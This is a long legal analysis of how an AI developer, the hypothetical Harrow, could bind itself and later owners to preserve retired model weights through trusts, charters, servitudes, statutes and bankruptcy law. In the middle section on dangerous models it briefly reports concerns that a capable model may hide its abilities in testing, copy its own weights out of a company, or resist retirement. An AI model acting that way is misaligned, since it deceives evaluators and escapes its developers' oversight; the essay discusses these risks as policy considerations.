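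Now suppose the buyer also takes the ten old models and signs the covenant. Five years later, a competitor offers it $30 million for them on condition that the sale is immediate and kept secret from the charity. The buyer accepts, and the competitor deletes every copy. The charity can claim $20 million from the buyer, which would still keep $10 million from the sale. The charity has no contract with the competitor. If the buyer has since paid out its money to shareholders and closed down, the charity may not collect even the $20 million.

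Charter clauses and covenants bind companies and the people who sign, and do not attach to the weights. The Class P veto offers slightly more protection, because a court might stop or undo a sale that Harrow made without the consent its charter required. But it cannot govern what a later owner does after a sale the charity approved. The fourth term is meant to fill this gap with a chain of contracts, which one dishonest seller can break.

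The preservation terms don't bind Harrow's lender, because its loan predates the Class P share. A buyer at a forced sale would owe the charity nothing unless the lender had agreed to make buyers accept those terms.

### Veto shares in bankruptcy

A company must authorise its own bankruptcy filing in the way its charter and state law require. Some lenders have therefore demanded a special share whose holder must approve any filing. Bankruptcy courts have tended to disregard such a share when its holder is really a creditor protecting a loan, because a company may not give up its access to bankruptcy in advance. They have been more willing to respect a veto held by a genuine investor with substantial money at stake.

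Harrow's charity would be neither a lender nor an investor, so its position would be uncertain. Harrow should not give the charity a veto over a bankruptcy filing. Such a veto would invite a challenge to the whole article, and blocking a filing might leave Harrow to run out of money without a court's supervision.

A veto limited to the weights would avoid that dispute, but it would lose most of its force once Harrow filed for bankruptcy. A bankruptcy court can approve an asset sale without the stockholder vote that Delaware law might otherwise require, and a Chapter 11 plan can rewrite the charter. In Chapter 7, a trustee replaces the board. The charity would hold one share with no economic value, in a company where even ordinary shareholders rank behind every creditor. If Harrow's later owner had signed the covenant and then filed for bankruptcy itself, it could try to reject the covenant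 as it could other contracts.

The charity should therefore use its powers while Harrow is solvent. The charter could also let the charity enforce Harrow's promise to deliver new models to the archive. If Harrow missed a delivery, the charity could go to court that month, while Harrow still had engineers to make the copy and money to pay for it.

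## The case against private binding: legislate, or leave the pledges revocable

Easements, trusts, deposits and charters all need a willing developer. If Harrow uses all of them, its ten models will be fairly safe, but the models of a rival that promised nothing will be no safer than before. One possible conclusion is that a legislature should impose the duty to keep weights. A more sceptical view is that nobody should impose it, and that a developer should remain free to change its mind.

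### What a statute could do that Harrow cannot

A statute binds lenders that never signed a preservation agreement and buyers that have never heard of preservation. It can also treat creditors more fairly than a private trust does. When Harrow sets up a trust, its managers decide how much of the company's property goes to old models. The lender can refuse to release its security, but the caterers, the landlord and the engineers with unpaid wages have no such power, and they may first hear of the trust when Harrow fails. A legislature can consult creditors beforehand, limit their losses and apply one rule to every developer, so lenders can price it into new loans.

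American law already has a procedure for patient records that a bankrupt health care business can't afford to store. Section 351 of the Bankruptcy Code, enacted in 2005, applies when the trustee lacks the funds to store the records as other laws require, according to the text in Justia's *Disposal of patient records* (2019). The trustee publishes a newspaper notice giving patients and insurers 365 days to claim the records, and also writes to each patient and insurer within the first six months.

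After the year ends, the trustee asks the appropriate federal agencies to take any remaining records. FindLaw's *Disposal of patient records* shows that no agency has to accept them. If none does, the trustee must shred or burn the paper records and destroy the electronic ones so that nobody can retrieve them.

Trustees seem to have made little use of this procedure. *Is the Bankruptcy Code Provision on Disposal of Patient Records Useless?*, an article by the law firm Farrell Fritz, explains that a hospital may have hundreds of thousands of patients, and that tracing and writing to them all probably costs more than storing their records. Some bankrupt hospitals instead arranged for a storage company to take all their records. The company digitised the paper records, destroyed old ones when the law allowed and charged patients and litigants for access. Several companies were often willing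 to bid for the work.

Notice would be much cheaper for weights because a trustee would need to write to only a few dozen archives. But Congress could not simply add the word "weights" to section 351, because the section relies on another law to require storage, and no such law exists for retired models. The section's last step is also to destroy the records, which protects patients' privacy but would defeat the purpose of a preservation law.

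### Documents without the model

*Article 18* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Each member state must also decide how those documents will remain available if a provider or its representative in that state goes bankrupt or closes before the ten years end.

This rule will take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices. National Law Review reports that the first date was originally 2 August 2026.

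The rule also covers only documents, not weights. The provider must keep the technical documentation, its quality-management records, any papers from the outside bodies that assess some systems, and its declaration that the system conforms to EU law. In 2035 an authority could have a complete file on a bankrupt company's model but no model to compare it with. Article 18 is useful for Harrow because it requires a government to plan for the bankruptcy, and the government will still exist afterwards.

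### A section 351 for weights

A law on preserving weights could combine the notice and waiting period of section 351 with a public body that must accept any weights nobody else will take. Suppose Congress had passed such a law and Harrow entered Chapter 7 on 1 March. The bankruptcy trustee would have two weeks to publish the names and hashes of the ten retired models and notify a list of archives. No cloud provider could delete the files for a year. The estate would pay the provider's ordinary storage charge ahead of other debts, up to a fixed limit. This charge would be small for Harrow's ten models.

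During that year, archives could apply for a copy, and anyone with a legal right to have a model deleted could come forward. The trustee could also sell the originals. The buyer could delete its own files at any time, but it would know that an archive was getting a sealed copy. If no archive applied, a public body named in the statute would have to take the copy. Without this requirement, many models would be kept for only one more year. A government agency could exclude any model it judged too dangerous to keep.

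Creditors would lose the storage charge and whatever extra a buyer would have paid to be the only holder. Congress could reduce the second loss by requiring the copy to stay sealed for ten years, and could compensate creditors for the rest from public funds. Existing loans would be harder to deal with, because Harrow's lender took its security before the law existed and might argue that the government was taking its property without compensation. The statute might therefore have to exempt older loans.

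These are good reasons to legislate, but they give Harrow little reason to do nothing in the meantime. Harrow cannot pass a law itself, and a law won't help a developer that fails before Congress acts. A private trust doesn't stop Congress from legislating later, and might give it an example to follow.

### The dead hand

Legislators can repeal a statute that turns out badly. Julia Mahoney, a property law professor at the University of Virginia who has criticised perpetual conservation easements for two decades, considers this an important difference between statutes and easements. She notes that governments routinely revise their regulations, but that there is no comparably well-tested way to end an easement.

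Mahoney (2004) points out in *The Illusion of Perpetuity and the Preservation of Privately Owned Lands* that an owner's control over property includes the power to limit what later owners can do with it, so greater freedom for one owner can mean less for the next. American land law usually protects later owners. No state, for example, still recognises the fee tail, a form of ownership designed to keep land in one family. Lawyers call such control by past owners the "dead hand", and Mahoney finds it curious that hardly anyone objects to it when the purpose is preservation.

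Her main argument, in *Land Preservation and Institutional Design* (2008), is that later generations will probably understand ecology better and may admire different landscapes, so it makes little sense to give them less authority over land. She calls the aim of severely constraining their choices "impossible to justify".

This argument applies at least as well to weights, because people have studied chatbots for much less time than forests. Harrow cannot know in 2026 which of its models will interest historians in 2060, or whether any of them matters morally. But much of the force of Mahoney's argument comes from the fact that preserving land prevents other uses of it, and storing ten models on a hard drive has no similar effect. Nobody can build houses on land that an easement reserves for farming, and Mahoney worries that easements make housing more expensive.

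The arrangement is still hard to change. A later owner with a good reason to delete a model may have to persuade two charities and perhaps a court. Mahoney is right that people who set up restrictions tend to assume that removing them will be easy.

Other property scholars have defended easements against her. Thompson, in *The Trouble with Time*, argues that an easement leaves the final decision to future generations, but moves it from a single private owner to a land trust or representatives of the public. Development becomes less likely but remains possible. Olmsted (2008), in *Representing Non Concurrent Generations*, defends perpetual easements more directly and rejects both a time limit and having no easement at all. Thompson's answer suits Harrow better, because Harrow's easement and trust already let outsiders approve the deletion of a dangerous model and could let them approve deletion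 for other good reasons.

### Promising before the facts are known

A developer that binds itself for its models' sake may be protecting models that have no welfare. Simon Willison, a sceptic about model welfare whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls current language models "a stateless bag of floating point numbers". If that is all they are, only the weights' value to research and history can justify a permanent duty to preserve them.

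If models have interests, they may not want to be stored. In its retirement interview with Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 described itself as "at peace" with retirement but hoped that its "spark" would endure in some form. That might mean a stored copy or later models that learned from it. Mowshowitz cautions that a model's answers depend heavily on who interviews it and how. He also points out that nobody can sensibly promise to honour unknown preferences. A future model might ask its developer to delete it, and a strict duty to keep the weights would force the developer to refuse.

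Dangerous models raise a similar timing problem. If Harrow accepts a duty to preserve a model on the day it releases it, it is promising to keep something it does not yet fully understand. Haggstrom considers developers' pre-release tests unreliable, partly because a capable model may hide what it can do. Users also go on discovering new abilities for months after a release. Haggstrom fears both that the weights might be stolen and that the model itself, or a related one, might copy them out of the company.

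Haggstrom also rejects Anthropic's hope that gentler retirement will make models less likely to resist it. In his view, a company should never have deployed an AI if it has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking that AI into dangerous behaviour. Mowshowitz's account of the policy is more persuasive and relies little on fear. He argues that models learn from how developers treated earlier models, much as people judge a stranger partly by how the stranger treats those without power. Haggstrom's principle might have been good advice before release, but a company can't use it to decide what to do with models it has already released.

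Companies may also make fewer promises if those promises are binding. Mowshowitz warns critics against effectively punishing Anthropic for doing something good, because that would create perverse incentives. One reader of his post asks what "significant use" means, who decides and whether anyone can appeal. A company bound by its pledge would need to answer such questions in advance, and its lawyers would probably choose narrow answers. Anthropic is already careful with expensive promises. For example, it has refused to guarantee access to every later model.

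This is a good argument against a law that turns public announcements into enforceable duties, because a company could avoid the duty by announcing nothing. It is weaker against a trust that Harrow chooses to create, although other developers might stay silent if they expected pressure to follow Harrow. It does not apply to a statute that covers every developer, including those that have made no pledge.

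### When a regulator orders deletion

A duty to keep weights can conflict with an order to destroy them. Mintz (2024) traces such orders to a 2019 settlement between the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The settlement required the consultancy to delete any algorithm derived even partly from data illegally collected from Facebook users. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement.

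The FTC went further with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. In 2017 the app began to group photos by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that Everalbum told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but that this was true only in three American states and the European Union. Everalbum had also combined millions of users' images with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it marketed to other businesses.

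The FTC approved the final order on 6 May 2021. It gave Everalbum ninety days to destroy models developed "in whole or in part" from the photos, according to Singer and Goodyear's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*. JOLT Digest reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this an "important course correction". In earlier cases, Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms they had built with the data.

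An order with the same "in part" wording would probably cover Harrow's whole model. Training on one document slightly changes weights that training on all the other documents also changes, so Harrow's engineers could not cleanly remove what the model learned from an unlawful source.

*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that other regulators and private litigants in several countries have begun to demand the destruction of models, and that the remedy has spread beyond its original use against unlawfully collected data.

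The FTC may be moving away from deletion orders. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that deletion was common in privacy settlements under former FTC chair Lina Khan, and names General Motors, Weight Watchers and Amazon among the companies involved. A newer settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas requires no deletion. The FTC has also withdrawn a 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* connects the withdrawal to the Trump administration's policy of removing barriers to AI. But a preservation duty meant to last fifty years will outlast many changes of policy, so it needs an exception for deletion orders even if regulators rarely issue them now.

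Without an exception for deletion required by law, an archive that received a valid deletion order would have to violate either the order or its own terms. A court would enforce the order and might suspect that Harrow had created the archive to evade the law. Harrow's documents already include such an exception, but it leaves two gaps.

A deletion order against Harrow may not bind an independent archive that holds a copy of the files. If it doesn't, Harrow would delete its files, but the archive would lawfully keep its copy, and the people whose data Harrow had misused would gain much less than the order was meant to give them. The archive should therefore have to tell the regulator about its copy and obey any order that the regulator or court extends to it.

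An owner might also welcome an order to delete its models. Everalbum's was a consent order, meaning the company agreed to its terms. A successor that no longer wanted to store old models could settle a weak claim by offering to delete them, then rely on the exception. French (2006), in *Perpetual Trusts, Conservation Servitudes, and the Problem of the Future*, warns of similar collusion over land, in which a developer and the holder of an easement agree to end it against the public interest.

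Harrow could guard against this by requiring the owner to notify the holder before agreeing to any deletion. The holder could then ask the regulator or court to accept sealed storage instead. Sealed storage might be enough if the aim is to stop a company profiting from a model, but it would not satisfy someone whose private letters the model can recite.

### Deletion is final, but so is theft

Supporters of preservation often argue that a later generation can end preservation but cannot undo destruction. Anthropic reasons similarly when it describes keeping weights as a way to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Mahoney disputes this argument as it applies to land. Forests have reclaimed abandoned New England farms, and by 2002 Americans were removing dams faster than they built them, although economists had once used dams as a standard example of irreversible development. Preservation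 can also be hard to reverse, because ending it means undoing legal arrangements as well as changing the land.

But she accepts that some losses are final, including the extinction of a species and the destruction of historic artefacts. The loss of a deleted model is also final. An engineer can delete a stored model in a few minutes, so how hard it is to end preservation depends almost entirely on the legal terms, which Harrow can write with this in mind.

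The argument is incomplete because theft is irreversible too. Suppose a stolen model would do $10 billion of harm, and thieves have a one-in-a-million chance of getting it in any year. These invented figures give an expected loss of $10,000 a year, at least fifty times the cost of storing two copies. For most retired models the expected loss is far smaller, so the case for waiting is very strong, but it may fail for a few dangerous ones.

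A reader of Haggstrom's post suggests a compromise for dangerous models. The developer would move the weights to an offline, maximum-security site where safety researchers could study them for a time, perhaps until a fixed deletion date. This would make theft less likely and might reveal why the model became dangerous. But if the potential harm is large enough, even a tiny remaining risk is too much, and Haggstrom is right that the developer should delete the model.

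For the other models, review dates would answer much of Mahoney's criticism. Owley's *Changing Property in a Changing World* calls for an end to perpetual conservation easements but still treats land preservation as necessary. Harrow could likewise have its trustee and enforcers reconsider each model every 25 years. If they did nothing, storage would continue, so that a missed meeting could not destroy a model. To delete a model because nobody could see any further use for it, they would have to vote twice, a year apart, and publish their reasons after the first vote, which would give historians a year to object.

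### Whether storage is enough

Some critics think that developers should do much more than store weights. Nobody can use a model that is only stored, so the people who relied on it have to go elsewhere. Mowshowitz reports that many of these critics responded to Anthropic's pledge by asking the company to publish the weights. He considers this unreasonable because it would expose trade secrets, and he doubts that it would be good for the models, since anyone could then do unpleasant things with them. But he wants some form of continued access to major models, even if it is slow and expensive.

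Commenters on his post disagree about how practical this is. One says that the processors reserved for an old model might sit idle 99% of the time, while engineers struggled to keep its code working as everything around it changed. Another suggests packing each model and its software into a container and loading it only on request. The first commenter replies that this would help, but new generations of processors would often break the container or make it very inefficient.

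Storage alone may still improve safety considerably. *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior* argues that a model's chances of getting what it values depend overwhelmingly on whether people avoid building a superintelligent AI that destroys everything. A model withdrawn for misbehaviour would therefore lose little, as long as someone kept its weights for later. A model that accepted this argument would care more about whether its weights would survive Harrow's bankruptcy than about being in service this year, so a pledge that Harrow's next owner could cancel would do little to reassure it.

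Continued access is better suited to a revocable promise. Its cost will change with the technology, and a developer that withdraws access can restore it later if someone has kept the weights.

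## Whether a restriction can bind later owners of something that is not land

A recorded easement on a house binds later buyers even if they promised nothing. By contrast, *The Availability of Post-Sale Contractual Restrictions in the Wake of Impression Products* (2024) describes a contractual restriction on goods as "personal to the promisor". Most American courts would probably refuse to enforce a restriction on Harrow's model files against later buyers who had not agreed to it, though California's courts might enforce one. Property scholars disagree about whether courts should enforce such restrictions.

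### Why courts treated goods differently

Until the mid-nineteenth century, a promise about land bound later owners mainly when it met strict technical conditions. In *Tulk v. Moxhay* (1848), the English Court of Chancery made it easier to bind them through equity, the branch of law in which judges could order people to keep a promise instead of just awarding damages. Such a restriction is called an equitable servitude. *Contract-Wrapped Property* (D'Onfro 2024) shows that American courts accepted these servitudes for land but almost always refused them for goods.

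Her main example is *John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman* (1907). A manufacturer sold medicine to druggists who agreed to resale terms, including prices. It sued a discount reseller that had bought from one of these druggists, knowing about the agreement but never joining it. The federal appeals court held that such a contract "cannot be annexed to a chattel" (a movable thing), even when the buyer has notice of it. On this view, Harrow could not bind a buyer just by showing it the preservation terms before the sale.

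That dispute concerned price control, and a ban on deleting old files does not raise anyone's prices, but the court's wording covered restrictions on use as well as resale. In a 1928 article, the law professor Zechariah Chafee thought that modern business might eventually produce restrictions on goods without the disadvantages of restraint of trade. A duty to preserve weights fits that description. Van Houweling notes that Chafee was less enthusiastic when he returned to the subject in 1956. *Personal Property Servitudes* (Robinson 2004) says that Chafee never fully explained why the law treats goods and land differently, and argues that the traditional hostility to restrictions on goods is misguided.

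### Fruit salad and an Oscar

California is the exception. In *Nadell & Co. v. Grasso* (1959), a company bought damaged containers of Kraft fruit salad and agreed to repackage the contents before selling them to consumers. It resold the fruit salad to a second company, which ignored the condition. The court enforced the condition against the second company to protect Kraft's good name.

In *Juarez v. Ward* (2023), the California Court of Appeal extended this reasoning to an Oscar. David Ward won the statuette for writing *The Sting*, and in 1974 he agreed not to dispose of it without first offering it to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences for $10. Decades later his former housekeeper, Maira Duarte Juarez, won a judgment against him for unpaid wages. Ward had few other assets, so she asked the court to order the Oscar's sale. The court refused. By then the Academy had bought the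 statuette back for $10, which went to Juarez.

The court applied the test from *Nadell*, which requires that a written agreement impose a reasonable restriction on personal property and that the later owner have notice of it. Juarez had learned of the Academy's right before she could take possession, and the court held that she could have no greater rights than Ward.

Harrow's preservation terms could pass this test. The opinion quotes the state's civil code, which treats all property other than land and things fixed to it as personal, so being intangible does not obviously exclude weights. Reasonableness is harder to show, because in both cases the court was protecting the reputation of whoever had made the thing, and a charity that wants to save a model for historians has no brand to protect. Harrow could argue that its own good name depends on keeping its promises, but that argument weakens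 once Harrow has sold its business. D'Onfro adds that courts elsewhere have not adopted the *Nadell* approach, and objects that the Oscar ruling could let debtors defeat creditors by giving a friend the right to buy at a low price.

The Oscar agreement also suggests better wording for Harrow's terms. It required Ward to offer the statuette back before disposing of it, but not to look after it. Harrow's terms could forbid an owner to delete its last copy without first offering that copy to the charity for $10 and allowing thirty days to accept. The owner could still sell the models freely, which matters because courts are especially suspicious of limits on resale. The owner would also have to do less to look after the models, and D'Onfro notes that few countries besides the United States and Israel let servitudes impose wide-ranging duties to act, even on landowners. An offer comes too late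 if the owner has let the drives fail, so Harrow should keep the duty of care, but in a separate clause. A court could then strike out the duty of care and still enforce the duty to offer.

### The objections, tested on weights

D'Onfro wants courts to keep refusing servitudes on goods. In *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited* (2024), Klerman and Bechtold make what they call the first sustained argument for them. Both sides write mainly about ordinary goods, whereas model weights are an unusual kind of property.

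The traditional objection is **information costs**. If courts enforce any restrictions on goods, every buyer has to look for them, including buyers of goods that carry none. D'Onfro's leading example is Tamko, a roofing shingle maker whose packaging carries a contract meant to bind later owners of the house. Some courts have enforced it, apparently without noticing that they were creating a servitude. If other manufacturers did the same, a homebuyer might have to study the terms of hundreds of products. Printing the terms on each product helps only for a while, since people cut out labels and web links stop working.

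According to a Jotwell review of work by the property scholar Christina Mulligan, the practical reason for treating land differently is that goods tend to be small, mobile, interchangeable and cheap, so searching for restrictions costs too much relative to what the buyer is getting. Weights are mobile too, but a company that buys a model is spending enough to hire lawyers and engineers, and only a few developers have models worth buying. The engineers can hash the file and look up the hash in a register.

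A dishonest seller could evade the register by altering the file slightly. The charity could guard against this by recording 10,000 individual weights on the day of the grant, at random positions that it keeps secret. A seller who altered a million of the model's trillion weights would have about a 1% chance of changing any of the recorded ones. The charity could check a file against its sample before a buyer paid, and the sample is so small that it would reveal almost nothing about how the model works. A determined seller could still reorder the weights so that the positions no longer matched, so the law would have to specify how much checking a buyer must do.

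D'Onfro also worries more broadly that servitudes would spread to everything. This is a good reason for judges to hesitate, because a ruling about model weights might be cited in a case about shingles. It is a much weaker reason for a legislature, which can limit the rule to trained models so that buyers of shingles have no new restrictions to search for. D'Onfro writes that legislatures, not courts, should recognise such servitudes if there are legitimate needs for them.

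Her second objection is **waste**. A restriction can turn a useful object into rubbish because nobody may repair, adapt or recycle it. A duty to keep weights prevents waste, since it forbids only the model's destruction and leaves the owner free to use it. Concern about waste even led a Missouri court in 1975 to stop executors from destroying a woman's house, as her will had ordered, because losing it would harm the whole community. That case helps Harrow only a little, because courts often let owners destroy their property and seem to treat buildings as special.

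Waste also arises when the holder of a servitude disappears and the owner has nobody to ask for a release. D'Onfro calls these orphan servitudes. Klerman and Bechtold would make registration a condition of enforcement. According to Donald Kochan's Jotwell review of their article, holders would also have to post current contact details so that an owner could find them and negotiate. For weights, the second charity in Harrow's terms could take over if the first stopped responding. If neither responded, the owner could end its duty by delivering a complete copy to a public archive.

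Klerman and Bechtold would also charge fees for registering and renewing a servitude. They compare these fees to Pigouvian taxes, which make people pay for the costs they impose on others. Suppose buyers make 50 model purchases a year and spend $200 on a search for each one. The searches cost $10,000 a year in total. If the register lists 500 models, each model's share is $20 a year, which Harrow could easily pay.

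Renewal fees are also supposed to remove servitudes that nobody values any longer, but this works badly for weights because the people who benefit most from an archived model may be historians in 2060, who cannot pay a fee in 2035. A charity short of money for one year could lose the model for them. Harrow should be able to pay for 25 years at once, which would cost $5,000 for ten models at this rate and match the review dates in its other documents.

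D'Onfro's third concern is the loss of ownership. People who own things outright can repair them, give them away and find new uses for them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people built cheap air purifiers from box fans and filters designed for ventilation systems. A binding contract that limited the filters to their intended use could have discouraged this. A preservation duty would not prevent such experiments. But a statute that let developers attach any restriction they chose to weights would be dangerous, because developers would soon forbid buyers to study the models or to train competitors from them. The statute should therefore allow only duties to preserve.

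Kochan defends servitudes by arguing that an owner's power to destroy a thing includes the lesser power to sell it on conditions. This is unconvincing, because destroying something places no burden on later owners. He argues more convincingly that a seller who attaches a restriction gets less for the property, which discourages frivolous restrictions. Harrow would bear this discount itself when it sold the models, at least while it could pay its debts.

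The last objection is **control by past owners**, which Mahoney raises against easements on land. D'Onfro adds that a court can sometimes release land from a restriction that changed conditions have made obsolete, but no such doctrine exists for goods. A statute on weights should give courts that power, because a later owner may not be able to rely on the goodwill of Harrow's charities.

D'Onfro also drafts fallback rules in case courts start to accept servitudes on goods. A restriction on use would bind a buyer who knew of it, unless it was irrational, unconscionable or an unreasonable restraint of trade. A buyer without notice would take the goods free of it. A duty to keep weights would generally be enforceable under these rules, except that resale shops and scrapyards could sell unlabelled goods free of any restriction, even to buyers who knew about it. If a liquidator sold Harrow's servers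 to a dealer in used hardware, the dealer would probably wipe the drives before reselling them. A law on weights should therefore require the liquidator to offer the files to the charity before the servers leave the building.

### Files on somebody else's computer

D'Onfro is less hostile in her short discussion of intangible property than in the rest of her article. She points out that much of what lawyers call intangible can be held, but only with the help of another object. Weights fit this description because they exist as patterns on drives. Because the owner of such property often needs an intermediary, a contract usually governs their relationship, and a court may treat the arrangement only as a service even though it could have recognized property.

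If Harrow's successor keeps the models with a cloud provider, the provider will own the drives but not the weights. A duty attached to ownership of the weights would therefore not stop the provider from deleting the files when the successor stopped paying. The charity would need its own agreement with the provider, including a right to notice and a chance to pay the bill.

D'Onfro also suggests that durable digital registries may reduce the problem of notice, and that people may expect digital assets to come with terms, as software does. She treats the second point as a question for research. That question is easier to answer for Harrow's buyers than for consumers, because a company buying a model would expect it to come with terms.

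Software licences already bind people who never dealt with the developer. Since installing a program means copying it, each user needs the copyright owner's permission and can get it only by accepting the licence. Van Houweling describes these licences as servitudes in effect, whether from Microsoft or the free software movement. But the method depends on copyright, which is doubtful for weights, and works only while the developer keeps that copyright. A buyer of Harrow's models would want to acquire every right Harrow had in them, and would then need nobody's permission.

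### What the buyer of a patent takes on

Patent law offers a better comparison, because some burdens on a patent pass to its buyer. A patent is a right to stop other people from using an invention. When the owner grants a licence, it gives up that right against the licensee. If it later sells the patent, it can sell only what it has left, so the buyer takes the patent subject to the licence and never acquires the power to sue that licensee. This does not require the buyer to keep any promise of its own.

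By the same reasoning, a licence that lets an archive keep and study Harrow's models should remain enforceable against a later owner of Harrow's trade secrets. But a licence only gives permission, while a duty to preserve requires someone to act, so the archive's licence does not oblige the new owner to keep the original.

The wording of a licence still matters. Intel had a licence from the chip maker National Semiconductor, and N-Data later acquired some of National's patents. Before the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, Intel and N-Data disputed whether the licence covered replacement patents that the patent office had issued directly to N-Data. Harrow's archive could face a similar argument over a compressed or converted version of a model, so its licence should name such versions.

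### The thousand-dollar promise

The closest precedent for a preservation pledge also involves N-Data. The FTC held the company to a public promise made by an earlier owner of its patents. The FTC set out the facts in the Federal Register (2008), and N-Data did not dispute the essential ones.

In 1994 a working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets technical standards, was designing a faster version of Ethernet, a system for connecting computers. Old and new equipment needed a way to agree on a common speed. National proposed its own technology, NWay, and disclosed that it had applied for a patent. The group was also considering several rival technologies and the option of leaving such a technology out of the standard. On 7 June 1994 National promised in a letter to license NWay to any maker of compatible products for a single payment of $1,000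 if IEEE adopted it. IEEE adopted NWay and published the standard in July 1995.

In 1998 National transferred the patents to Vertical Networks, a start-up founded by former National employees. Vertical received a copy of the letter beforehand, and the agreement made the transfer subject to existing licences, including any on patents that "may be encumbered" by a standard. By 2001 manufacturers could no longer realistically abandon NWay. Vertical wanted new revenue, so in March 2002 it told IEEE it was replacing the old offer with a promise of "reasonable" terms. It then demanded far more than $1,000 from equipment makers and sued several of them. In late 2003 it transferred the patents to N-Data, a company that Vertical's patent lawyer owned and ran. N-Data knew about the 1994 letter but refused a cheque for $1,000 from Dell.

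In January 2008 the FTC (2008) announced a complaint against N-Data and a settlement, which its commissioners had approved by three votes to two. The agency alleged an unfair method of competition and an unfair business practice, but not a breach of the main antitrust statute. Under the settlement, N-Data had to offer each manufacturer the $1,000 licence before enforcing the patents. If a manufacturer ignored the offer for 120 days, N-Data could sue, but it then had to offer a licence for $35,000. N-Data could transfer the patents only to a single buyer that agreed to obey the same order. Harrow's merger covenant tries to impose a similar condition on the next owner by contract.

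N-Data argued that IEEE's rules did not expressly make such letters irrevocable until January 2002. In its September 2008 reply, the FTC was not persuaded, because manufacturers had understood the promise to last as long as the standard or the patents. It wrote that "[s]ticking to an original commitment is not a change" and made the order final.

### What the case leaves open for pledges

Competition Policy International describes the promise as tied to the patents and not only to the firm that made it, "at least in this one case". N-Data settled without admitting a violation, so no court tested the FTC's theory. The FTC said in its analysis that breaking an earlier commitment is not enough by itself to make conduct unfair. It considered N-Data's conduct unfair because a whole industry had adopted NWay relying on the promise and could no longer switch away from it. Deborah Platt Majoras,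 then the FTC's chair, dissented because the majority had not identified a meaningful limit on its theory. She also called it "insupportable" to use consumer protection law for the benefit of large companies.

Deleting a retired model would be hard to fit into this theory. The FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Deleting a stored file does not raise the prices anyone pays, and a historian's loss is not obviously a consumer injury. If Harrow had dissolved, a successor could also argue that the pledge had ended by its own terms, an argument National's successors could not make about the 1994 letter.

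Contreras (2015), in *Patent Pledges*, argues that the law should enforce only pledges that are likely to make others in the market rely on them. He catalogued more than 150 patent pledges made outside standards bodies, such as Tesla's 2014 promise not to sue anyone who used its technology in good faith. He sorts pledges by motive: to persuade others to adopt a technology, to advance a shared goal, to restrain the company itself, or to do good and gain publicity.

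Anthropic's pledge mostly fails this test, as it would fail the test for promissory estoppel. Its models might rely on the pledge, but they are not market participants. Harrow could write a more enforceable pledge by promising customers something they would use. For example, it could offer hospitals the right to have a retired model re-tested whenever a patient disputes an old diagnosis. If a hospital chose Harrow over a rival for that reason, deleting the model would cause an injury that a regulator could recognise.

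Contreras (2015), in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges*, would go further. Borrowing from securities law, he would let anyone in the relevant market enforce a public pledge unless they had knowingly rejected it, and he would bind later buyers of the patents to the pledge. A court that accepted this theory could bind Harrow's successor without proof that a particular customer had read the pledge. But the theory is a scholar's proposal, and it would apply only if a market depended on the stored models.

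Contreras also identifies obscurity, impermanence and the transfer of patents as the main weaknesses of pledges, and recommends a public register with government incentives to use it. After the N-Data case, some leading standards bodies changed their rules to require patent holders to take steps to bind their successors, according to the National Academies. Apparently, they did not want to depend on the FTC to hold successors to the pledges.

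### Harrow's buyer, with notice and without

Suppose Harrow has promised a charity that it will sell its old models only subject to the preservation terms. Harrow then runs short of money and sells the models without those terms to a competitor, which plans to delete them.

Even if the competitor knew about the promise, a court that followed *Hartman* would let it delete the files. The charity could sue Harrow for breach of contract. It might also sue the competitor for interfering with that contract, if it could show that the competitor deliberately caused the breach. D'Onfro warns that this claim usually leads to damages, and the charity would have trouble putting a price on its loss. In California, the charity could ask for an order against deletion under *Nadell* and the Oscar case. It would have a reasonable argument, but no court has yet applied those cases to files or to a charity's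 interest in history.

If the competitor did not know of the duty, it takes the models free of it almost everywhere. *Nadell* requires notice, and so do D'Onfro's fallback rules. A buyer that failed to check would be bound only if the duty were recorded in a register whose entries count as notice.

If the California Supreme Court held a buyer with notice to a duty to preserve weights, that would settle the question in California, but it would not bind courts elsewhere or affect buyers without notice. An act of Congress that created weights easements and such a register would solve both problems. The act would need an exception for buyers who made a reasonable check but were deceived by an altered file.

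Until Congress acts, Harrow should at least make it hard for a buyer to claim that it did not know about the restriction. Harrow can put the terms in the documents that every bidder reviews, in a text file stored beside the weights, and in a dated letter that each bidder must acknowledge before seeing the models.

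## Whether the duty would survive a bankruptcy sale

A buyer that knows about a duty can still escape it if the seller is bankrupt, because a free-and-clear sale under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code can remove other people's interests in the property sold. Notice alone would therefore not protect a charity that holds a restriction over Harrow's models. The charity would need either a right that the court cannot remove or a term in the sale preserving the restriction.

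### From the filing to the sale order

Suppose Harrow files for Chapter 11. Its managers then have most of the powers of a bankruptcy trustee, including the power to sell assets under section 363. They also owe the creditors a duty to raise as much money as they reasonably can. One court called this duty "Bankruptcy 101", as quoted in Debtwire's *They're not over until the court says they're over*.

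For any sale outside the ordinary course of business, the managers must give notice and get the court's approval at a hearing. In a large case there are usually two hearings, and at the first the managers ask the judge to approve the auction rules. Bidders then compete, and the managers choose the "highest or otherwise best" bid. At the second hearing, the judge considers objections and signs the sale order.

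The words "otherwise best" leave some room for a lower bid. When the pharmacy chain Rite Aid sold its Thrifty ice cream business, it accepted $19.2 million although a losing bidder offered $20.05 million after the auction. The judge deferred to Rite Aid, which doubted that the late bidder could pay and suspected it of breaking the auction rules. Harrow's managers could probably prefer a slightly lower bid that was more certain to close. It is much less clear that they could give up money to help historians, because the creditors would bear the loss.

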